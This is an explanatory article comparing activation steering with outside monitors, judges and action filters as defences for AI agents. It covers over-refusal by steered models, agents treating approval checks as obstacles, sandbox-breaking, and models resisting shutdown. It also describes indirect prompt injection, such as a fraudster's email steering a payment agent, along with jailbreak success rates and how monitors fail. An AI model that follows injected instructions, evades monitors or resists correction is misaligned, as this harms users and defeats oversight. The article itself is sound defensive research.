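# Steering a Model from Inside or Monitoring It from Outside: Layered Defences for AI Agents

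## How an AI agent works and where a defence can act

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it send email, edit files, browse the web or move money. Its mistakes can therefore do more than produce bad text, as a chatbot's do; they can empty an account. To keep an agent safe while it runs, developers can change the model's internal computation, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to it, which researchers call steering. They can also leave the model unchanged and use separate components to read its text and block its actions. A middle course is to use software that reads the internal computation without altering it and then acts from outside. Which of these can stop a given mistake depends largely on where in the agent's work the mistake occurs.

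### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words encoded as integers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns such a model into an agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model processes the prompt and generates new tokens, often beginning with some reasoning. It then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The growing text that the model works from is called its context.

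Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers that the model only emits a request to use a tool, and other code carries it out. For most tools, that code belongs to the developer, who can therefore inspect every call before it runs. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only afterwards.

### Instructions hidden in data

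Tool results enter the same context as the user's instructions, so attackers can use them to influence the agent. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to a conversation could still influence it by planting instructions in material the application was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this technique, known as indirect prompt injection, on real products, including Bing's chat feature.

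Prompt injection has no clean fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He notes that database engineers beat SQL injection by strictly separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely and that designers should plan for some attacks to succeed. Attackers are already trying it. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

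Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice for £4,200. The agent opens the invoice, which lists the supplier's bank account. It also searches the mailbox and retrieves an email in which a fraudster, posing as the supplier, tells the company to use a new account number. The agent then proposes transferring the money to the new account.

Researchers test agents on similar cases. The banking tasks in Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment, include a request to pay a bill from a file. *VIGIL* (2026), a proposal for defending agents, includes a case in which an agent pays an invoice with a falsified amount. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classes such attacks as parameter manipulation, meaning that the agent picks the right tool but fills in a wrong argument. This makes the invoice difficult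 for a defender, because the user did ask for a payment and the amount is correct. Real suppliers also change banks sometimes, so the email is not obviously suspicious.

### Reading and changing activations

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of processing stages called layers. Each layer adds its own result to the list it receives and passes the sum on. Activations are the lists that the model computes for each token at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, an early model used in the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), each list has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a choice of next token.

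Since layers work by addition, a developer can add something too. The basic steering formula is

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is a list of numbers of the same length as h that represents a direction, and α is a number that sets how strongly h is pushed in that direction. The later layers compute from h' instead of h. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

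Most methods find v by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds a refusal direction this way from two sets of harmful prompts, one that the model refused and one that it obeyed, so that the difference reflects refusal more than harmful subject matter. Adding a good direction can have a large effect. When Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" direction to GPT-2 XL at the best layer, more than 90% of its continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

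Plain steering applies the push to every input, including harmless ones, while conditional steering applies it only when a detector signals risk. In Kwon and colleagues' method, the detector measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. The method applies the push only if this average is above zero.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and outputs a risk score, changing nothing. Its usual form is

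p = σ(w·h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight, and the constant b shifts that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Developers obtain w and b by fitting the formula to labelled examples.

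The meaning of p depends on the labels and on when the probe reads the activations. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the probe reads them before the model has generated anything, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt will draw out a harmful response. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) score a response token by token as the model generates it, reusing activations that the model has already computed. Smoothing the scores across neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from triggering a detection. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the raw total without applying σ and counts a total above zero as a detection, which is the same as p above 0.5.

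The two formulas are closely related, since a probe measures an activation along a direction and steering moves the activation along one. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use v·h to measure how strongly a feature is present in an activation h, where v is a direction of length 1. Steering adds αv to h, which raises that measurement by exactly α, because v·(h + αv) = v·h + α. Both methods need white-box access, the ability to read or change a model's activations or weights.

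### Components outside the model

A guard classifier is a separate model that developers train to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It usually runs at the two ends of the loop, checking the user's request and the model's answer. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treated these as two different tasks because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. Their classifier outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates, such as violence or criminal planning.

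Safety classifiers are now part of major products. The classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research tasks, and another Claude model answers the blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version. It considers the protection equally robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

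A model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to assess another model's text or proposed action. It needs no special training and can read the whole record of a task, so it can compare what the user wanted with what the agent is about to do. Its weakness is that it must also read the attacker's text. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore score their tests with ordinary code that checks the final state of the simulated bank account or mailbox, because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over a language model used as the evaluator.

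A trusted monitor is a model judge, often weaker than the agent, that its operators believe is not working against them. Operators use one in case the agent itself has harmful aims. A second copy of the agent would be a poor judge because it could share those aims. An older or smaller model may understand less of what it reads, but operators have better grounds for trusting it. In the invoice fraud, the agent is merely deceived, so the monitor's usefulness depends on whether the same email deceives it too.

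An action filter checks a proposed tool call before it is executed, using either fixed rules or a model judge. The developer's own code runs this stage. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how the company's toolkit for building agents lets developers control tools and permissions here. David C most emphasises safeguards at this stage that use no language model, because they limit what a confused model can do, whatever text has reached it.

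| Layer | When it acts | What it reads in the invoice case | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | While the model processes the email and writes the transfer request | Nothing; the push is the same whatever the email contains | Make the model more likely to question the new account |
| Conditional steering | The same, once its detector signals risk | Activations, through the detector | The same, while leaving most harmless tasks alone |
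| Probe | While the model processes the email or writes the request | Activations | Output a risk score for another component to act on |
| Guard classifier | Before the model receives the request and after it answers | "Pay this invoice" and "I have paid it"; also the email, if the developer passes it through | Block the text |
| Model judge or trusted monitor | After the model proposes the transfer | The request, the invoice, the email and the proposed transfer | Object that the new account comes only from an unverified email |
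| Action filter with fixed rules | Just before the transfer runs | The amount and the account number | Refuse any account that is not on the approved list |

The fixed rule looks strongest here, but only because the company has a list of approved accounts. The same rule would delay payment to a supplier that really had changed banks, and it would allow a transfer of the wrong amount to an approved account. A guard classifier in the style of Llama Guard has little to detect, since neither the request nor the final message contains anything unsafe. Steering is the only layer in the table that can change what the agent proposes, but whether it would do so here depends on the steering direction. A direction built from harmful requests may do little against a polite email about bank details.

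### Where the methods came from

Both families took their present shape in 2023. Turner and colleagues trace steering back to Dathathri and colleagues, who in 2020 used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations, and to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 searched for a steering vector by repeated optimisation. Turner and colleagues computed a usable direction by simple subtraction, from as few as two prompts. Also in 2023, Li and colleagues steered models towards truthful answers, and Zou and colleagues grouped a range of such techniques under the name representation engineering. Safety soon became a main application. *Inference-Time Steering for Safety*, a 2025 ACL conference tutorial, highlights a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction governs refusal in many chat models. Guard classifiers grew out of online content moderation. Inan and colleagues, at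 Meta, found existing moderation services unsuitable for chat assistants because these services did not distinguish between the user and the model and enforced a fixed policy that customers could not change. In December 2023 they released Llama Guard, with its weights, so that others could adapt it.

### Measuring a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the model or agent to do the harmful thing. In the invoice case, an attack succeeds if the money goes to the fraudster. AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal is met. In 2024, its attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate attack detector was added.

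Newer models resist attacks much better. The technology news site The Decoder reported, from Anthropic's own documentation, that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

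A single figure can mislead, though, because the attacker's success rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, it withstood all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. Emails cost a fraudster almost nothing to send, so the rate after many attempts is more relevant to the invoice example.

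A detector also has a false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. If a company pays 1,000 genuine invoices a month, a rate of 5% means 50 held payments. The rate depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases. A threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

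Researchers use AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The result depends on the test data. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), probes on the same small model, Gemma-3-4B, reached 0.969 on one collection of posts and 0.817 on another, where people often wrote about self-harm in metaphors. An operator also can't tell from a high AUROC how many harmless payments a given threshold will hold up.

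### Defence in depth

Security engineers usually combine several kinds of barrier, so that if an attack gets past one, another may still stop it. They call this defence in depth. David C recommends a similar combination against prompt injection, with hard limits on what the system can do, techniques that make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, and logs detailed enough to reveal an attacker's early failed attempts. The company with the invoice could likewise steer its model towards caution, have a model judge review each payment and keep a list of approved accounts. The protection each layer adds depends on how often it stops attacks that the others miss, and a single attack may defeat several layers.

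## The case for steering the model's activations

Advocates of steering point out that a guard classifier or an action filter can stop a bad payment but can't make the agent propose a better action. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, argue that outside guards mainly "supervise, block, or verify" actions, whereas steering changes the computation that produces the next action. In the invoice case, if a filter blocks the transfer, the agent still has the fraudster's email in its context and may try the payment another way. A well-steered agent might instead ask the supplier to confirm the new account.

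Luo and colleagues add that risk builds up over many steps. Creating an empty script and changing its permissions are harmless on their own, but they become part of an attack if the agent later writes malicious code into the file. A guard that checks one command at a time would allow the early steps. The model's activations depend on everything in its context, so they may contain signs of where the task is heading. This argument applies more to guards that see only part of the record than to outside guards in general, since a model judge can also read all of it.

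A related argument for steering is that it can act while a model is still writing out its reasoning, before it answers. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used two model judges to score the reasoning and final answers of 15 models against twenty safety principles, on about 41,000 prompts per model. For all 15, the reasoning was more harmful than the answer on average. The differences were tiny, at most 0.03 on a five-point scale, because most prompts drew nothing harmful at either stage. In the worst cases, though, a model worked through the details of a crime and then refused to help. If users or other software can see the reasoning, a control that edits only the final answer comes too late. An outside monitor could check the reasoning too, but it would have to hold the text back until it had finished checking.

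Steering is also quick to set up, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) report in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

### Building a direction from examples

The direction v is usually the difference between two averages, as in the general formula in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026):

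v = (average of h over D⁺) − (average of h over D⁻)

D⁺ is a set of activations from cases where the model showed the wanted behaviour, and D⁻ is a set from cases where it did not. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a refusal direction by running the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. It records the activation at the last token of each prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to respond.

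Suppose activations had only three entries, and the average was (4, 1, 2) for refused prompts and (1, 1, 3) for answered ones. Subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (3, 0, −1). Its second entry is zero because the averages match there. Adding this direction at strength 2 to an activation of (1, 2, 3) would give (7, 2, 1), which the later layers would then use.

What the direction represents depends on the examples used to find it. If all the refused prompts are about weapons and all the answered ones are about cooking, the direction will partly represent weapons. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by using harmful prompts in both sets, and Lee and colleagues use harmless instructions in both. Lee and colleagues attach 100 pairs of opening words to each of 100 instructions, with one opening in each pair that refuses ("Sorry I can't") and one that complies ("Sure!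 Let me"). This gives 10,000 pairs in which only the response differs. They average the activations over the opening words, then find the single direction along which the two groups vary most, instead of subtracting one group's average from the other's.

The developer must still choose a layer and a strength, usually by trial and error. Weak steering may have no effect, and strong steering can make the text incoherent. Steering can also change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for traits other than refusal can weaken refusals.

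Skifstad and colleagues object that a fixed push doesn't account for how later layers will transform it. Their method sets a target for the measurement v·h at each layer and scales the push by the shortfall, so an activation already on target gets no push. It also uses a simplified model of the later layers to predict how they will transform each change.

### Always-on and conditional steering

Always-on steering has an obvious drawback. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal direction to a small chat model, Qwen 1.5, it refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their alternative, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), adds a switch to the basic formula:

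h' = h + f · α · v

The switch f is 1 when the input looks like something to refuse, and 0 otherwise. CAST sets f using a second direction, c, which represents a type of content. Lee and colleagues built a "harmful" version of c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless instructions. While the model runs, the software measures the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c, and compares the result with a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, regardless of magnitude.

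An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, it selected layer 7 and a rule that turns steering on when the similarity falls below 0.048. Once on, steering stays on for the rest of the response. Developers can also reverse the comparison to build an assistant that refuses everything except, say, health questions.

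In Lee and colleagues' tests, CAST raised Qwen 1.5's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts, but only from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and the switch has performed much worse on other material. Sheng and colleagues found that three models with CAST scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems, apparently because the switch misclassified the problems as harmful requests. Kwon and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST. A faulty switch can go unnoticed until users bring a new kind of task, whereas an always-on direction would have failed visibly from the start.

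Kwon and colleagues' own switch, which averages over all layers, left accuracy on the same problems at 74.3%. However, in their comparison of switches on Llama 3.1, it caught only about 77% of harmful prompts, while a version that read a single layer caught about 90% but raised many more false alarms.

Li and colleagues compute an average safe activation and an average unsafe one for each of twenty safety principles. They push the model's current activation in the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one, but only when it is closer to the unsafe average. On new prompts, this reduced the number of unsafe outputs by 11%, 42% and 31% in three open reasoning models. The model with the best balance between safety and accuracy kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests.

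Most of these methods push the model towards refusal. For an agent, a bare refusal is little better than a block, because the job stops either way. Kwon and colleagues come closer to producing the better next action that advocates promise. Their method first pushes the model towards refusal, then gradually shifts to pushing it towards explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative. On Llama 3.1, the share of harmful requests that drew a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of alternatives that contained something unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. These were chat requests, and an agent that carries out part of a harmful request may do more damage than a chatbot that answers part of one.

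### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

Sheng and colleagues do away with the on-off switch. Their method, AlphaSteer, computes the push from the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength of the steering, and Δ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The aim is to find a Δ that turns the activations of harmless prompts into values close to zero and those of harmful prompts into the refusal direction r.

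They build the matrix in two stages. They first collect activations from many harmless prompts and look for directions in which these activations have almost no component. Together, these directions form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation h that lies in the null space, so Ph is close to zero for any harmless prompt that resembles the sample. They then fit a second matrix, Δ̃, so that Δ̃Ph is as close as possible to r for a set of harmful prompts. The finished matrix is Δ = Δ̃P.

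Suppose again that an activation has three entries, and that the third is always zero for harmless prompts. P then keeps only the third entry. A harmless activation of (3, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), and the model gets no push. A harmful activation of (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), which Δ̃ can turn into r. Real activations don't fit this pattern exactly, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions in which harmless activations are smallest as if they were zero. Harmless prompts therefore get a very small push instead of none.

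Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B blocked 24.7% of the attacks. Always-on steering raised this to 99.4%, but the model's average score on four tests of usefulness fell from 63.8 to 2.4. AlphaSteer blocked 98.2% and kept the score at 62.4. It blocked 91.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and 97.3% on Qwen2.5 7B, again with little loss of usefulness. Sheng and colleagues did not establish whether it works on larger models or large reasoning models.

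The mathematics protects only harmless inputs that resemble the sample. A later comparison, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this limit matters. The researchers tested four steering methods on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took 50 harmful prompts that it had answered and generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours of each. Half the neighbours shared the prompt's structure and half shared its alarming words. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the range across the four models. AdaSteer, the one method not yet described, varies the strength of the push according to a measure of harmfulness.

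| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18–40% | 97–99% | – |
| Always-on steering | 87–96% | 28–67% | −6.2 to −21.6 |
| CAST | 59–83% | 71–91% | −0.1 to −3.4 |
| AdaSteer | 77–89% | 65–96% | −2.5 to −11.9 |
| AlphaSteer | 66–93% | 74–96% | −2.5 to −10.3 |

With AlphaSteer, three models answered more than 94% of the harmless neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 74%, and it mostly refused prompts that shared the form of a harmful one. AlphaSteer also lowered the MMLU scores of two of the models by about 10 points, a drop that Sheng and colleagues' four tests of usefulness had not shown.

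CAST did better on MMLU than its failures in mathematics would suggest. Canesse and colleagues tuned every method on separate validation data, so CAST's switch may depend heavily on tuning and on the type of text. A good general score was still a poor guide to side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by less than a tenth of a point, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell by 26 points.

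### Agent MechSuits

All of these tests used single prompts, but Luo and colleagues applied steering to agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They assembled 194 tasks, 98 malicious and 96 harmless, and ran them in isolated environments with three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In most of the malicious tasks, the user asks for the harmful result directly.

The researchers labelled individual steps, because a malicious task can include innocent ones. A step counted as harmful only if it carried out an attack or put one in place. They used automatic rules and two language models to generate the labels, which human reviewers then corrected. They also wrote harmless steps that imitated the form of malicious commands, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the form alone. They trained and tested the probe on different tasks.

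The Agent MechSuits system reads the activation at the last token of the context, at one layer near the middle of the model, before the model writes each action. A linear probe turns this activation into a risk score. If the score is low, the agent carries on as normal. If it is high, the software adds the same number, α, to ten entries of the activation at that layer, for every token in the context. These are the entries the probe weights most heavily in telling harmful steps from harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention changes only these ten of the 4,096 entries in each activation.

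The right value of α differs from step to step, so an outside judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searches for it. The judge tries a value, reads the action the steered model produces, and scores it for safety and usefulness, with slightly more weight on safety. It repeats this with other values until the scores stop improving, and the system then uses the best action found.

The probe classified 99.2% of test steps correctly for Llama, 97.5% for Qwen and 95.4% for Gemma. The best outside detector was Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge, for Llama (96.2%) and Gemma (89.5%), and the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 for Qwen (94.9%). Other judges did much worse, and GPT-5.2 scored only 49% to 68%.

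This comparison favours the probe, which learned from the benchmark's own labels. The judges had only a general instruction to flag anything that might threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. For example, most of the mistakes made by AGrail, an outside guard, were false alarms over routine work such as counting files or deleting ones the user wanted removed. The Gemma figures also need care because 72 of the 86 test steps were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 84%.

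Luo and colleagues also tested whether the probe could give an early warning. It raised an alarm one step before the harmful action in 12 of 13 cases for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. But every case in this test led to harm, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored perfectly. Luo and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

To test steering, the researchers took the first harmful step in each malicious test task and had the model write it again with a defence in place. They compared Agent MechSuits with a self-reminder, a text telling the model to act responsibly, and with RepE, an earlier steering method from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering. The last column shows how often the output was degenerate, meaning the model repeated itself or stopped mid-sentence.

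| Defence | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, Gemma 2 9B | Degenerate output, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 2.2% |
| Self-reminder | 47.6% | 82.6% | 64.3% | 3.7% |
| RepE | 42.9% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 7.2% |
| Agent MechSuits | 16.7% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 18.5% |

These reductions are large, but the samples are small. The attack rates are based on about 42 cases for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. For Gemma, successful attacks fell from 13 to 2. Five repeated runs gave similar average attack rates of 16.7%, 5.2% and 17.1%, respectively. However, in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a text reminder worked better than steering on agents that had obeyed an injected instruction.

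### How much of the effect comes from steering

The clearest objection to steering is the rise in degenerate output, which was worst on Llama, at 28.3%. Advocates promise that steering will produce a better next action, and a garbled command does not meet that standard, though it may be harmless.

A deeper problem is that Luo and colleagues kept the outside judge in every variant they tested, so their results can't separate its contribution from that of the chosen direction. The judge needed about eight attempts for each flagged step, and picking the best of eight actions is itself a defence.

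Their tests with random changes suggest that the direction explains only part of the effect. Steering ten randomly chosen entries instead of the probe's ten still reduced attack success to 26.2% on Llama and 26.1% on Qwen. A completely random direction reduced it to 40.0% and 30.4%. Disturbing the model and letting a judge choose among the results therefore produces much of the reduction by itself. The probe's ten entries did better than random ones, but on Llama the difference was about 4 cases out of 42.

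The method is also sensitive to its settings. Steering five entries instead of ten worked equally well on Qwen and produced no degenerate output, but on Llama attack success rose to 64.3%. Steering only the last token cut Llama's degenerate output to 2.4%, with attack success at 26.2%. Many operators might prefer that trade-off, but they would have to experiment to find the right settings for each model.

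The full system disrupted harmless work less than these figures might suggest. Luo and colleagues took harmless tasks that each unprotected agent had completed and reran them with the full system on. The Llama agent completed 95.7% of them, the Qwen agent 91.3% and the Gemma agent 93.2%. The probe rarely raises a false alarm, so most harmless steps go ahead without steering. Even so, a company could expect to lose about 40 to 90 of every 1,000 routine tasks that such an agent would otherwise complete.

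### Injected instructions

In most of these tasks the user was the attacker. Luo and colleagues also ran a smaller test on indirect prompt injection, using Qwen2.5 7B and cases where the attack had worked.

The probe did not reliably flag the attacks. It was trained on tasks with an openly harmful request, whereas the activation now mixed a harmless request, ordinary tool output and the attacker's goal. The researchers then applied steering manually at the step where the injected text entered the context. Attack success fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, with no degenerate output. The agents ignored the injected instruction, refused it or returned to the user's task.

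Luo and colleagues call this a gap between detection and control, because a direction too weak to reveal an attack can still change how the model responds to it. The result supports the advocates' central claim, since some agents returned to useful work, which a block alone would not have achieved. But the experiment did not demonstrate a working defence, because the researchers already knew where the attack was.

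The invoice fraud is an example of this gap, because the danger arrives in an email. Steering at every step that reads outside data would remove the need for detection, but it would bring back the drawbacks of always-on steering. Alternatively, something other than this probe could trigger the steering, and Luo and colleagues suggest specialised injection detectors or software that tracks which data came from untrusted sources. They also advise against using Agent MechSuits alone, and recommend adding isolated environments, limits on permissions, checks on individual commands and review of high-risk cases by a person or a model.

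## The case for judging text and actions from outside

Advocates of outside layers start from the controls that Luo and colleagues recommend adding to steering, such as limits on permissions, checks on commands and human review. They think a company should be able to limit what an agent does without understanding the model that drives it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued this in an October 2026 essay, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". In security, an insider is someone with authorised access who might do harm, knowingly or not. According to Financial Express' *Insider risks*, Nadella puts AI models in this category because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) had made the same comparison in June for models inside government agencies.

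Nadella proposes to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but can't approve or execute it. In the invoice case, the agent would prepare the £4,200 transfer and something else would decide whether to send it. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists the essay's seven principles, which also include readable records of every meaningful action and permissions that the model can't change. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

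Microsoft wants its own models to cooperate with such controls. Its draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. But it concedes in the draft that written objectives alone can't ensure that a model behaves as intended, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. An outside control is useful because it doesn't depend on that training succeeding. Nadella offers principles rather than measurements, though, so the case for outside controls depends on how they perform in tests.

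### Independence from the model

An outside layer needs only text and tool calls, so a company can use it with a rented model it can't inspect and keep it when changing models. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, the researchers had to learn a separate direction for each of six models, because the models differ in their number of layers and the length of their activations. A rule that limits payments to approved accounts works the same way with any model.

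The company can also write the policy itself, test it on past cases and log each decision. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, the company publishes the policy that guides the reviewing agent in Codex, and enterprises can customise it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give another reason to separate the reviewer from the main agent. Developers optimise the main agent to finish its task, so it may come to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A separate reviewer has a single decision to make, which makes the policy easier to evaluate and improve.

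A model judge is less portable than a rule because the model behind it can change without notice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one version of a judge from a vendor and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a version label that Yang had recorded for every call.

Outside layers can also stop the transfer outright, whereas steering can only make it less likely.

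### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier does little against the invoice fraud, since it finds nothing unsafe in the user's request or the agent's final message. Checking the fraudster's email as well would hardly help. The evidence of fraud is that the account number in the email differs from the one in the invoice, and neither text looks dangerous by itself.

*UniGuard* (2026) lists failure types that fit this case better, including incorrect tool arguments and too much trust in tool results. To recognise them, a guard needs the trajectory, the full record of a run with its tool calls and their results. Guards built for chat perform poorly on such records. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested existing open guard models on trajectories from OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer. When GPT-5.5 drove the agent, the guards averaged 38.8% accuracy, worse than a coin toss.

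### Model judges and trusted monitors

OpenAI's Auto-review is a model judge used in a product. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files and edit a chosen folder but has no network access. To act outside the sandbox, it must ask permission. A second Codex agent then receives the proposed action and a condensed record of the session. It weighs what the user wanted, what the policy allows and how much damage the action could do, then approves the action or denies it with a reason.

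The transfer in the invoice case would need such approval. The judge could deny it, explain that the new account number comes only from an email, and suggest confirming the change with the supplier.

That reason partly addresses the complaint that blocking an action leaves the agent without a better next step. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its staff's agents, 720 needed review and the judge denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

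Trębacz and colleagues also tested the judge on artificial dangerous actions. It denied 90.3% of those in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 99.3% of those resulting from prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test included injections with other goals, such as deleting or tampering with data, though the researchers often agreed that the missed actions were too minor to block.

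For many companies, the alternative to a judge is a person who approves each action, and people do this badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, in which a model judge checks each tool call, blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but Claude Code's ordinary users also approve most requests (97%).

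Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. The judge may not account for the whole drop, because Auto-review mode also restores the sandbox. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to prevent.

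Models judge less well in other tests. *OSGuard* (2026) tested whether they could sort single actions by desktop agents into allowed, unrelated and unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 60.2% correctly. The models did well on actions from a standard set of desktop tasks but poorly on runs with risks added by the researchers.

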